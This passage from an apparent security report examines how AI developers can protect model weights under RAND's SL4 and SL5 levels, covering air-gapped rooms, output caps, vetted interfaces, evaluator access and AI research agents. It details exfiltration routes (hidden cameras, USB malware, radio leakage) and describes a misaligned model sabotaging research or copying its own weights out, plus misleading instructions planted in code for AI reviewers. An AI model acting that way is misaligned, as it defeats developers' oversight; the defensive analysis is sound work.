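Greenblatt also suggested that an intruder might use the data centre to distil the model into one small enough to send out under the limit. He thought this would be hard to hide, because the training would occupy many GPUs for a long time. An intruder who only ran the model could hide more easily among millions of legitimate requests. To catch unauthorised use, the developer could compare the work its GPUs have done with the requests in its logs. An intruder who controls the servers might be able to falsify both records, so the measurements should come from equipment outside the intruder's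 reach, such as meters on the power supply.

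## What does an isolated machine protect against, and what does it cost?

An intruder needs some connection, even a slow one, to run a model on its developer's servers. An isolated machine, RAND's alternative C, has no outside connection, which prevents this. Researchers have to use it in person, but they can run any code on it and see unlimited output.

### Inside the room

To isolate the machine, RAND refers to its SL4 rules, which require developers to remove cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and antennas, and to remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Speakers are included because software can use them to send data as sound. At most 50 people may use a room with such a machine, compared with 100 for rate-limited access.

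The arrangement assumes that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a very safe assumption for weights. If someone copied them from the screen by hand as hexadecimal digits, at four bits each and 3,000 digits to a page, each page would hold 1.5 KB. A 1 TB model would fill about 670 million pages. Even compressed a hundredfold, to 10 GB, it would fill nearly 7 million.

It is a bad assumption for small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is 64 hexadecimal digits, which fit on a sticky note, and a researcher can remember an idea for a better training method.

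The assumption also fails if someone gets a camera into the room. A high-definition screen has about 2 million dots. If a program showed the weights as black and white dots, a hidden camera that read ten screens a second would record about 2.6 MB a second, or 10 GB in just over an hour. This would be easy because the room doesn't limit output, which is also what makes it attractive to researchers. RAND warns that it may become harder over time to be sure that people aren't carrying digital technology. Glasses with built-in cameras already look much like ordinary glasses.

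Researchers also need a way to bring in new code and data if no storage device may enter the room. A one-way link into the room would work. A checked USB stick is more convenient, but allowing one makes an exception to the rule that the whole arrangement depends on.

### Stricter isolation at SL5

At SL4, the systems that hold the weights may still have a few controlled connections to the outside. At SL5, RAND wants the weights either in the sealed modules it proposes for everyday use or on what it calls a completely isolated network. It expects the isolated network to house training and whatever research needs direct access to the weights. The rules are much tighter than at SL3:

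- Nobody may use the system alone, however senior or trusted, and several armed guards protect the area at all times.
- Technicians physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, antennas and USB ports, because an attacker could reverse a software setting.
- Inspectors check every device often, for example weekly, for drill holes, swapped cables and hidden electronics.
- Several people must review and approve anything that leaves, including paper documents, and this should happen rarely.
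- Data leaves encrypted, on easily destroyed media that can hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. RAND suggests optical discs.
- No more than 50 GB may leave in a month, counting every form of communication together. The sealed modules are exempt.

RAND also allows external connections for "production-critical uses", which is a little odd for a network it calls completely isolated.

The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month looks surprisingly loose. For a 1 TB model, it allows 600 GB a year, twelve times as much as RAND's SL4 example. This is partly because the SL4 limit is a percentage of the model's size while the SL5 limit is fixed, so the comparison changes with the size of the model.

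| Size of the model | SL4 example (5 percent a year) | SL5 limit (50 GB a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 50 GB a year | 600 GB a year |
| 12 TB | 600 GB a year | 600 GB a year |
| 100 TB | 5,000 GB a year | 600 GB a year |

An SL5 system must also meet all the SL4 rules, so the 5 percent cap should still apply to any continuous connection. Unlike the 5 percent cap, the 50 GB limit also counts data on discs that people carry out by hand.

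Data is much harder to steal unnoticed when it has to leave on a disc. An attacker in another country who has taken over an SL4 server can use its whole allowance day and night without anyone else having to act. At SL5, somebody must request each transfer, several colleagues must approve it, and a person must carry the disc past the guards. For a 1 TB model, each disc may hold up to 10 GB, which permits a DVD (4.7 GB) but not a standard Blu-ray disc (25 GB). A thief who wanted a 100 GB copy would need 22 DVDs, spread over at least two months.

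This protection depends on how well reviewers check the data. Fifty gigabytes of plain text is about 17 million pages, more than any committee can read. Reviewers can do their job properly only if the usual amount of data is far below the limit, or if software can check most of it. They also have to look at the data before anyone encrypts it.

The size rule for discs also has a weakness, because RAND compares a disc with the full weights but elsewhere advises developers to assume that a thief needs a tenth of that or less. If a thief could compress a 1 TB model a hundredfold, it would fit on a single 10 GB disc. Basing the rule on a tenth of the weights would reduce the disc to 1 GB, roughly the capacity of a CD. The developer of a 1 TB model should probably also set the monthly total well below 50 GB.

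### A whole company behind an air gap

RAND's isolated room is for a few dozen people. The draft SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 uses two layers to extend the idea to most of a company's research.

The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centres and offices joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

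The inner layer consists of Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks that hold the most sensitive models and every system that uses their weights directly, including those for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run there, and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

The draft therefore combines all three of RAND's arrangements, but mostly their restrictions. The signed code serves as a vetted interface, the hardware cap limits output, and the surrounding network is isolated. In RAND's isolated room, a researcher can type a command, look at the result and immediately try something else. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding in the enclaves, so a researcher there would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it.

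The outer network is meant to make up for this. Staff can quickly test ideas there with code that hasn't been through full human review. Less sensitive models can run there too, so a researcher could find most of the mistakes in her program before she submits it for signing. The powerful model inside an enclave can also write a short experiment plan and send it to weaker models in the outer network to carry out. A plan uses very little of the output allowance.

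A developer couldn't serve the public from such a network, because the public can't reach anything on it. Thiergart and colleagues' main example is an AI company close to automating its own research, whose best model earns more by doing research inside the company than by answering customers. A company that still makes most of its money from customers would find their draft much harder to accept.

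### Training in more than one building

Each Weight Enclave must fit in one building, and enclaves must not connect to each other directly over a network. When a transfer is too big for the output limit, staff have to carry it on encrypted physical media.

This is a serious problem for a developer that wants to train one model across several sites. In the usual method, each site uses its share of the training examples to calculate changes to the weights, and the sites combine these changes before continuing. At 16 bits per weight, one uncompressed set of changes for a model with 500 billion weights takes up 1 TB, as much as the model itself. Any output limit high enough to let these changes through would therefore also let the weights out.

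Thiergart and colleagues mention a workaround, which they call speculative. The sites could do reinforcement learning separately and exchange their changes to the weights once a day on physical media. A three-month run would have about 90 exchanges, whereas ordinary training combines the results after every step, often thousands of times a day. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than other training, since much of the computing goes into producing attempts rather than updating the weights. Even so, this approach may not produce an equally good model. The sites would also have to transport a drive holding as much data as the model itself every day.

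The draft leaves open whether the rule is necessary. An encrypted link between two enclaves would lead only to another guarded building, so the main danger is that an attacker breaks the encryption or takes over the equipment along the way. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether any long-distance connection can withstand the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row, and have asked for evidence. Until someone settles this, the safest plan is to fit the whole training run in one building.

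### A data centre that only runs finished models

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 facility that a developer could build now with proven technologies. The facility has to do much less than the systems in the 2024 report or the draft standard, because it runs models that are already trained and doesn't have to support training or open-ended research.

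The design strictly separates the facility into parts and connects them with one-way data diodes. If requests come in through one diode and answers go out through another, an attacker could still send a malicious request, but couldn't get a reply back along the same line or send commands in through the line for answers. The equipment has very few features and the software doesn't change, so the designers could also formally verify the rules for passing messages between the parts. Subverted software could still hide weights in the answers, so the facility would also need an output limit.

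Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reported on a similar exercise. Steve Comer works at RAND, and he and William Young used a method from safety engineering that begins with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and only later considers particular attacks. They repeatedly removed steps and features that the data centre could do without. They ended up with these choices:

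- Users accept delays, and the service needn't always be available.
- The software is fixed, and there is no networking.
- The equipment is custom-made for this one purpose.
- Very few physical goods come in.
- As few people as possible work on site.

Comer and Young compared the result to a factory and concluded that adding security controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". That is a strong claim for a short set of slides, but it is consistent with RAND's distrust of general-purpose hardware at SL4 and above.

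RAND's 2026 report recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but says the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. Emergency response would presumably need faster answers than Comer and Young's design offers. The report also recommends that interested organisations start on detailed design and prototypes, so its claim that the facility can be built today is based on the parts being available. A working prototype would be much better evidence.

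### How attackers have reached isolated networks

Isolated networks are common in defence and heavy industry, so there is a record of attacks on them. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malicious software built to attack such networks, spanning 15 years. All of them were for espionage and used USB drives to move data in and out.

The attacker typically infects an ordinary office computer with malware and waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive. An employee, usually unaware of the malware, then carries the drive to the isolated network, where the malware collects documents and hides them on the drive. The employee later carries it back. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks* describes a campaign that was still using this method when researchers discovered it in December 2025.

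This is encouraging for alternative C, because a room with no working USB ports and no storage devices allowed inside blocks the route that all 17 used. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* adds that all the tools targeted Windows and that more than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcuts or automatic-start files on the drive. A stripped-down machine needn't support either. The thieves were also after documents, which are tiny compared with a model.

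Enforcing the rule is the hard part. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that attackers can drop USB sticks in a car park and wait for someone to plug one in, and that this had worked several times at American nuclear sites. Security staff know about the sticks, but they may not know that anyone can buy a $180 USB cable with a wireless device hidden inside. Nevo hadn't seen reports of an attack with such a cable, but a guard who stops every phone and memory stick might still let new cables through.

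ESET's survey also can't show how often isolation fails, because it counts only malicious software that somebody found and made public. An employee who copies files on purpose needs no special software, and a successful spy may never be discovered. People may have mattered as much as USB drives to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iranian industrial equipment and became public in 2010. RAND cites one news report that a Dutch mole helped the operation and another that the worm came in through hacked suppliers.

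In Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, the head of India's air force draws the same conclusion about his own networks, saying that because outsiders can't attack the isolated networks directly, the threat now comes from insiders. Colleagues sometimes notice an insider's worrying behaviour. According to US defence research that RAND cites, people had seen such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases in which an employee was convicted of taking information out. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but most cases had no such warning on record.

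Researchers have shown many more exotic ways to get data across an air gap, including sound and radio signals from the computer's own parts. As of December 2021, none had appeared in a publicly disclosed attack, according to ESET's news site WeLiveSecurity (2021). Radio signals can leak secrets, though. Hindustan Times recounts how Bell Labs engineers in the 1940s picked up radio noise from an American army cipher centre about 80 feet away, across a street, and recovered three-quarters of its messages within hours.

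For AI developers, such signals threaten keys much more than weights. At an assumed 1,000 bits a second, a hidden signal would take two and a half years to carry even a 10 GB copy of a model, but only a quarter of a second to carry a 256-bit key. RAND asks for protection against the simplest kinds of electronic eavesdropping at SL4, and at SL5 for the standard governments apply to top-secret rooms.

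According to Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* and a Czech report on an investigation that the security company Sygnia published in June 2026, Chinese hackers reached a network with no internet access through a public web server rather than USB drives. They broke into the server and worked inwards from one machine to the next. The oldest traces dated from 2016.

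RAND wouldn't call that network isolated, because internal connections led to it. Many companies might, if they only checked whether its machines could reach the internet. The same risk matters for the draft SL5 standard because its Weight Enclaves accept code and requests from the outer network, which covers offices as well as data centres. An attacker who got into an office could try to move inwards in the same way, though the hardware cap on the enclave would still slow the theft.

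Incoming data can also do harm, because training data or code might contain hidden attacks on the models. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want all outside data to wait in a separate staging area while software screens it and people review whatever the software flags. They admit that nobody can yet reliably detect such attacks by a skilled attacker.

### What isolation costs

The building rules in the draft standard show what a developer would pay for in RAND's isolated room, though RAND doesn't give a price. The rules follow the US government's standards for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind them. If sensitive material is left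 out in an empty room, guards must be able to respond to an alarm within five minutes.

A developer can't add most of this to an ordinary data centre quickly. The goal behind the draft is for AI companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if suitable buildings already exist. Renting may not help either. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet even its SL4 isolation rules, though a more specialised service might.

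Staff are another large expense. RAND expects a security team of about 100 people at SL4, compared with at least two dozen at SL3, and SL5 adds the armed guards and the rule that nobody works alone. Two researchers can watch each other, so the rule doesn't necessarily double the number needed, but they have to be there at the same time. The draft also requires an escort throughout the visit for anyone without the highest internal clearance, including air-conditioning technicians.

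The lost research time is probably a bigger drawback, and harder to measure. Researchers have to travel to the room, leave their phones outside and work without the internet. Where only signed code may run, mistakes also take longer to fix. If testing and signing took one working day, a program that needed ten corrections would take two weeks to get right, while a researcher at an ordinary computer might finish it in an afternoon. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures like these, which slow people down and make it harder to work together. Some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless only a few dozen people have access, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

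Repairs take longer too. Under RAND's SL5 rules, engineers may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even when a critical system is down. There is no backup way to recover a lost key, so whatever it encrypted is lost for good. In the break-in that Sygnia investigated, the hackers had altered the software that checks passwords, and a mistake in replacing it could have locked the real administrators out. Without an internet connection, the team couldn't download clean copies. Centrum.cz reports that the team had to build a replica of the whole system in a laboratory and test each step there first.

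Each additional isolated site needs its own guards, inspections and reviewers, and it holds another complete copy of the weights that a thief might reach.

### Isolated models for governments

Governments are natural customers for this arrangement because they already have isolated networks and people trained to run them. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) call air-gapped AI systems a strategic necessity. They worry about what happens to an organisation's own data when it uses a language model over the internet.

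An air gap works well for the government, which wants to keep its questions and documents from leaking. The developer, however, wants to keep the weights from leaking, and that also depends on who has access to the isolated machine. If the government's administrators can read the disk, the developer has given them a copy of the weights, and the air gap protects that copy only from everyone else.

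A deployment like this would break RAND's rules for SL4, which bar third parties from accessing the weights or the protected systems. RAND's solution at SL5 is the sealed module. Until such a module exists, a developer that supplies a government has to trust the government's staff or send its own staff to run the machines.

The developer also can't see how people use the model unless someone reviews the logs and carries them off the isolated network. Every update to the safeguards has to be carried in by hand. A government may want to keep the logs from the developer, since they would show what its analysts were asking. The contract should therefore specify in advance who reads the logs, who may copy the weights, and what happens to the weights when the agency moves to a newer model.

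## Which kinds of work suit which arrangement?

An isolated room gives researchers the most freedom, but most jobs don't need it. To choose an arrangement, a developer can ask what the job does with the weights, how much data has to leave, how often the code changes and how many people take part. The security team can review code line by line if it stays the same for months, but a researcher who rewrites her code every hour needs either a limit on how much data it can send out or an isolated room.

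Some of the matches in the table, such as pairing public inference and fine-tuning with the vetted interface, come from RAND. The others follow from the four questions, and the entries for people are rough guesses.

| Work | What it does with the weights | What has to leave | How often the code changes | Who takes part | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public inference | Runs the model | Answers, in huge amounts | Seldom | Anyone | Vetted interface |
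| Internal use | Runs the model | Answers | Seldom | Most staff | Vetted interface |
| Pretraining | Reads and changes every weight | Progress records | Little during a run | Dozens | Isolated network with reviewed code |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Runs and changes the model | Progress records, sample answers | Weekly or daily | Dozens or more | Vetted interface; rate-limited access for new methods |
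| Interpretability | Reads internal calculations, sometimes weights | Summaries | Hourly | Dozens | Rate-limited access; isolated machine for browsing |
| Debugging | Anything | A few statistics | Within minutes | A few at a time | Rate-limited access; isolated machine for the hardest faults |
| Safety evaluation | Runs the model without its safeguards, sometimes fine-tunes it | Scores, some transcripts | Tests change often, operations seldom | Dozens | Vetted interface |
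| Outside audits | The same, sometimes with internal calculations | Findings | With each audit | Small teams | Vetted interface; supervised work for the deepest tests |
| AI research agents | Runs the model, may experiment on it | Code and plans, potentially in huge amounts | Constantly | Thousands of copies | Vetted interface for running them; capped output for their experiments |

### Running the model for customers and staff

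A public service has little choice of arrangement, because its users are strangers who can't be allowed to run code next to the weights or visit a guarded room. They need only one operation, and its code changes slowly enough for two people to review every update. But a busy service produces far too much output for a strict cap.

Most employees who use the model at work need the same operation as customers. However much the developer trusts her, an employee who wants help with a program gains nothing from being able to read the weights, but an intruder who took over her laptop could use that access to steal them. Staff may reasonably get higher usage limits or models that customers can't use yet, through an interface that is as narrow as the customers' and at least as well monitored.

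### Training and retraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The training program reads and changes every weight repeatedly, so it has to run on the machines that hold them. Very little data has to leave those machines. At 20 tokens per weight, a model with 500 billion weights trains on 10 trillion tokens, or about 40 TB of text, while the record of its progress takes up a few megabytes. An isolated network with a one-way link for incoming data suits this well, and RAND expects training to take place on an isolated network at SL5. The security team can also review the code in advance, since it shouldn't change much once a run has started.

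This arrangement is hard on the engineers who keep the training run going, because they can't fix faults from home. The developer also has to guard the checkpoints, the saved versions of the half-trained model, since each is another copy of the weights. If a training run spans several buildings, the links between them may have to carry as much data as the model contains, which would rule out a strict output limit.

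RAND's separate forward and backward passes for fine-tuning keep a malicious loss function away from the weights, but they send out a lot of data. If the model represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers, each pass returns at least 16 KB per token. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would therefore send out more than 3 TB, three times the size of a 1 TB model, so the two passes can't be used this way under a strict output limit.

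A developer could instead offer the whole fine-tuning procedure as one reviewed operation. The researcher uploads her examples and picks a loss function and settings from an approved list. The server trains the model, keeps the new weights, and returns a progress record and some sample answers. This should cover most routine fine-tuning. A researcher inventing a new training method needs rate-limited access, which lets her run any loss function but limits how much data she can send out.

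Reinforcement learning also needs something to judge the model's attempts. If the model is learning to program, for example, another computer has to run its programs and check the results. A million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at about 4 bytes a token, come to 40 GB, or four years' output at 10 GB a year. The computers that run the attempts therefore belong inside the limit. But because they run the model's untested programs, the developer should keep the weights on separate machines.

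### What interpretability researchers need to take out

Interpretability researchers sometimes study the weights themselves, but much of their work is on activations, the numbers a model calculates at each stage as it processes text. Consider a model with 80 stages, or layers, each of which passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At 16 bits a number, the activations for one token take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB.

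With RAND's quota of 1 GB a month, a researcher could take out the activations for about 760 tokens, or 570 words. If 50 people shared a limit of 10 GB a year, each could take out the activations for about 150 tokens a year. These figures leave out the intermediate results within each layer, which can be several times larger.

A serious study may need activations for millions of tokens. The activations for one million tokens would take up 1.3 TB, more than the weights of a 1 TB model. The analysis therefore has to run next to the weights and send out only summaries.

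This works well for many questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. She can train a probe, a formula that multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers from one layer by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a single score. The server might train the probe on a million tokens, processing 16 GB of activations from that layer. It then sends her 16 KB of coefficients and 2 KB of scores for 1,000 test statements.

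Some results are too large to leave the server. For example, researchers train second networks that break a model's activations down into features people can recognise, such as a topic or a tone of voice. A simple one with 100,000 features would have about 1.6 billion weights of its own and take up 3.3 GB, so it would have to stay on the server, where researchers would look up individual features.

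Activations can also reveal the weights. A researcher who has 8,192 sufficiently different inputs to a matrix, and the matching outputs, can solve for the matrix. An output cap still helps, because she would need to extract at least as much data as the matrix contains. A vetted interface that returned unlimited activations would let her reconstruct the weights, even if none of its operations read them directly.

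Rate-limited access seems right for most interpretability research. The isolated machine is better when a researcher doesn't yet know what she is looking for, because she can look through raw activations there until she finds a pattern. She can then write a program that measures the pattern under an output limit.

RAND noted that the usual interpretability and debugging tools meet none of its three constraints. A developer could still use these tools in an isolated room or behind an output cap, but would have to build those protections around them.

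### Sending experiments to the weights

Researchers already have tools for studying a model that runs on somebody else's computer. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, described a pair of them. NNsight is the software on the researcher's machine, and NDIF is a shared service that hosts models with published weights. An experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes her experiment in ordinary programming notation, but the program doesn't run yet.
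2. NNsight turns it into a graph, a list of operations that shows where each one connects to the model.
3. Her computer sends the graph to a server that has already loaded the model.
4. The server runs the model and carries out her operations at the right points.
5. She receives only the values that she marked for saving.

In one example, the researcher sets three of the numbers inside a small Llama model to a high value, which makes it complete "The truth is the" with the opposite of its usual completion. She needs only the model's output to see the effect.

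Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, an earlier system that shares a model across many people's computers. To change an activation with Petals, researchers must download it, edit it and send it back. NDIF makes the change on the server and can calculate the result there too. This made NDIF much faster in a test that copied activations from one run of a model into another.

Computing the results on the server would also use much less of an output allowance than sending out the activations. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens each, one layer's activations in the 8,192-wide model take up about 8 MB. If the researcher only wants to know how far each change shifted the model's preference between two answers, the server can send 32 scores in 64 bytes.

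Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say they designed the system with companies' need for secrecy in mind and that companies could adopt it. That seems plausible, but a developer would have to add restrictions. NDIF lets users work with a copy of the weights so that one person's experiment can't damage another's, but if the weights are secret, that copy is what a thief wants. NNsight also supports all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning toolkit, and researchers can combine them into almost any calculation. The developer would at least have to limit what researchers can save and cap the total output.

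The graph does make checking easier, because the server has a complete list of the operations before anything runs. Software can then reject a graph that tries to save a weight matrix. A disguised attempt would be much harder to catch, such as one that passes carefully chosen numbers through the matrix and saves the results. A service like this could use automatic checks to stop the obvious abuses and an output limit to contain the rest.

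Anthropic's internal research system Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a model on a remote cluster, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Rate-limited access is meant to provide the same freedom, but Garçon would also need an output cap to count as rate-limited. Because one person's code could interfere with another's, each user needs a separate running copy of the model. A model with 530 billion weights needs about 1 TB of GPU memory, so each researcher would occupy at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB each.

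Researchers can save some of this expense by starting on public models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 percent of those published since February 2023 still used weak models, which scored below 40 percent on MMLU. This suggests that researchers can develop many methods on a public model and bring only the later experiments to the secret weights. It doesn't show that small models are good enough, because Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues partly attribute their use to the difficulty of running large ones.

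### Finding faults

Debugging is harder to plan because an engineer doesn't know in advance what she will need to see. If training starts to produce nonsense, she may write a dozen small programs in an hour, each based on what the last one showed. She couldn't work this way if every program needed a security review.

But she may need little output. If the model has 80 layers with seven weight matrices each, the server could report the largest, smallest and average values in each of the 560 matrices, along with the number of invalid entries, in about 9 KB in total. That might well be enough to find the layer where the trouble started, and it fits easily within any of the output limits RAND suggests.

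The danger to the weights comes from tools that collect everything in case it is useful. When a program crashes, many systems can save the contents of its memory to a file so that engineers can study the failure. If the program was running a model, that file may contain the weights. The developer has to keep such files on the protected machine and make sure no maintenance software sends them to an outside supplier.

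Many faults also occur in a model with the same design but random weights, which need no protection. Engineers could look for a fault there first, with any tools they like. If it appears only in the real model and they can't explain it from statistics, a few of them can use the isolated machine.

### Safety tests and outside evaluators

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon. The tests change often, but they mostly use the same few operations on the model, so a vetted interface suits this work. Ten thousand answers of 2 KB each take up 20 MB, but if software inside the protected system grades them, only the grades need to leave, and those fit in about 1 KB. Keeping the transcripts of successful dangerous answers inside is also safer.

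Testers often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since refusals can hide what the model can do. This version would be more useful to a thief than the public model, so it needs at least the same protection, and the interface should log its use even though the usual filters are off.

Outside evaluators want similar access, but the developer has less control over them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both third-party access and preventing model theft as unsolved problems, and notes that broad access may conflict with security.

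*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what evaluators could do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, they can send queries and read answers, and may also see the model's written reasoning or use versions without safeguards. Grey-box access adds some internal information and lets them fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access includes all activations and gradients and lets them choose their own loss function.

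| What the evaluators get | What it helps them find | How a developer could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to versions without refusals or filters | Abilities that the safeguards hide | Vetted interface |
| Logits or log-probabilities | How likely the model is to behave in a certain way | Vetted interface with a limit on total output |
| Fine-tuning on their own data | Abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out | Vetted interface that trains on the server |
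| All activations and gradients, with any loss function | Dangerous abilities or behaviour that queries miss | Rate-limited access or an isolated machine, under supervision |

Token probabilities help evaluators measure dangerous behaviour that is rare. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only send queries and read the answers needs tens of thousands of attempts to see it a few times. If she can also see the probability of each token, she can calculate the chance of that answer directly. But an attacker can use the same probabilities to learn something about the model's design, as the 2024 attack on OpenAI's models showed.

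Evaluators had received much less by early 2026. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), access is often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion, and grey-box and white-box access is "currently highly limited". Charnock and colleagues report that the testing organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Access had improved somewhat, as some evaluators had received more time and seen the models' written reasoning. OpenAI also confirmed to METR, which tests frontier models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own.

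White-box access doesn't have to include the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could do much of this work through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or could come to the developer's premises. *Frontier AI Auditing*, however, includes the weights in its definition of white-box access. An evaluator who can read the weights directly would break RAND's rule even if she were trustworthy, so a contract that promises "white-box access" should state whether the evaluator can do so.

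RAND's rules for outsiders also become stricter at higher levels. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and at SL4, third parties may never enter the protected system. Outsiders may still use the model through a gateway, as a public API shows, so a remote vetted interface should be acceptable, but letting an evaluator sit down at an isolated machine would not be. For the deepest tests at SL4, the developer's own staff would probably have to run the evaluator's code and return the results.

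The evaluator would then have to trust that the staff ran her code unchanged on the right model. Attestation from a trusted execution environment could help her check this, once the hardware is good enough. Charnock and colleagues point out that such tools are still too inefficient or inconvenient for reliable use at scale. For instance, secure enclaves may require everyone involved to be online at once.

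Evaluators need enough time as well as access. An evaluator with one week can't spend several days waiting for a background check or a code review. The developer could vet regular evaluators in advance and let them test their software on an older model, so that only the final version of the software needs approval. A longer evaluation period also has a drawback, since the developer may change the model before releasing it.

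Some outside evaluators test the developer's security rather than the model. RAND wants outside experts to attack the system, and at SL3 they should receive employee passwords and any other access that would let them test another part of it. This is hard to reconcile with keeping every third party out at SL4. One solution would be to give these testers a realistic copy of the system with worthless weights.

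### AI agents as users of the weights

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that competition may drive companies to hand most of their software research and development to AI agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, AI will likely cross thresholds for automating AI research before anyone has SL5 protections in place.

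An agent can run on the protected weights, as any user's chatbot does, and it may also write programs that experiment on them. A vetted interface is enough for running the agent, but the programs are harder to accommodate.

Thiergart and colleagues would run most agents' experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges in the surrounding isolated network. The agents can then change their programs as often as they like, because the programs can't reach the most sensitive weights. Many experiments don't need those weights, since agents can test a new training method on a smaller model first.

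Everything the agents write still has to leave the enclave to reach those machines, so it counts against the output limit. Suppose 1,000 agents each write 100 tokens a second. At 4 bytes a token, they would produce 400 KB a second and use up an allowance of 10 GB a year in about seven hours. A person who reads all day gets through less than a megabyte of text, so a limit that is high enough for human researchers may be far too low for agents.

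The agents could send out much less if they passed only short plans to weaker models outside, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. A five-page plan is about 15 KB, so the same 10 GB would cover about 1,800 plans a day. The weaker models would then write the programs and might make mistakes the agents would have avoided. The developer would also have to keep most of the agents' reasoning and discarded drafts inside, where people could inspect them later.

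Some experiments need the protected weights, for example when an agent tries to improve or understand the model it runs on. Under the draft standard, someone has to test and sign each program before it can use them. Suppose a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour and an agent writes 3,000 an hour. Ten reviewers would have to work full time to keep up with one agent, or twenty if every program needed two approvals.

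Other AI models could review the programs, but an attacker might plant misleading instructions in the code. Thiergart and colleagues list such inputs among the threats. A model that reviews its own code might also overlook its mistakes. A more dependable way to reduce the review work is to let agents change only the settings of programs that people have already approved. That would suit a search for the best training settings much better than research into new methods.

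For work on new methods, rate-limited access seems more promising than reviewing all the code. A hardware cap limits how much data can leave, and it works equally well whether a person or an agent wrote the program and whether or not anyone has read it. But an output cap can't stop a program from damaging or secretly altering the weights, so a developer that relaxed the draft standard's ban on unapproved code next to the weights should at least give each agent its own disposable copy of the model on a machine inside the enclave.

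Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend, as a kind of insider. It might sabotage research or try to copy its own weights out. Their first draft relies on defences against human spies that also work against such a model, and leaves specific measures for later versions. Until then, a developer shouldn't let agents approve code, change output limits or request transfers. It should also count the output of all a researcher's agents against her own limit, or she could get around it by starting more agents.

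### How many people should have access

RAND's ceilings at SL3 depend on what people can do with the weights:

- At most 100 people may run arbitrary code under an output limit.
- At most 50 may use an isolated network with direct access to the weights.
- At most 20 may make copies of the weights.

Access through a vetted interface has no such limit, although RAND would reserve the more flexible operations for people with a specific need. RAND doesn't say whether the three groups overlap. If they don't, up to 170 people could have special access. Permissions have to be renewed periodically, so a researcher who needs the isolated room for a month can then give up her place to someone else. This turnover makes the limits less restrictive than they look, but it also gives spies more people to approach.

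Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut access much further, for example to the low tens of people, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that better interfaces can ease much of this conflict between security and productivity by letting people do more of their work without being able to take the weights.

A simple calculation supports this. Sella Nevo's example assumed a 2 percent chance that any given employee would leak the weights. If ten people can each copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one of them does is

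1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18 percent.

Now suppose 20 people can make copies, but two of them must approve each copy. The chance that at least two of the 20 are willing to leak the weights is about 6 percent, and those two would still have to find each other. By this measure, the larger group with the two-person rule is safer. The estimate is crude, because the 2 percent is a guess and an attacker might take over two people's accounts without their knowledge.

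The experts may also have meant different things by access. If it means being able to copy the weights, RAND's limit of 20 is already close to the low tens. If it includes anyone who can run a program under an output limit, 100 is several times too many. But each of those 100 people could take out at most 12 GB a year under RAND's quota, and much less if the developer also caps the total, so it makes little sense to count them the same way as people who can take the whole model.

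RAND's claim depends on developers building good interfaces. If the approved tools are slow or lack a common function, researchers will ask for exceptions, and managers under pressure will grant them. The engineers who write and approve the interface code also become a new security concern. RAND would protect the ability to edit that code in the same way as access to the weights, because someone who can change the interface may be able to remove its limits for everyone.

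## How far do developers and rules apply these arrangements?

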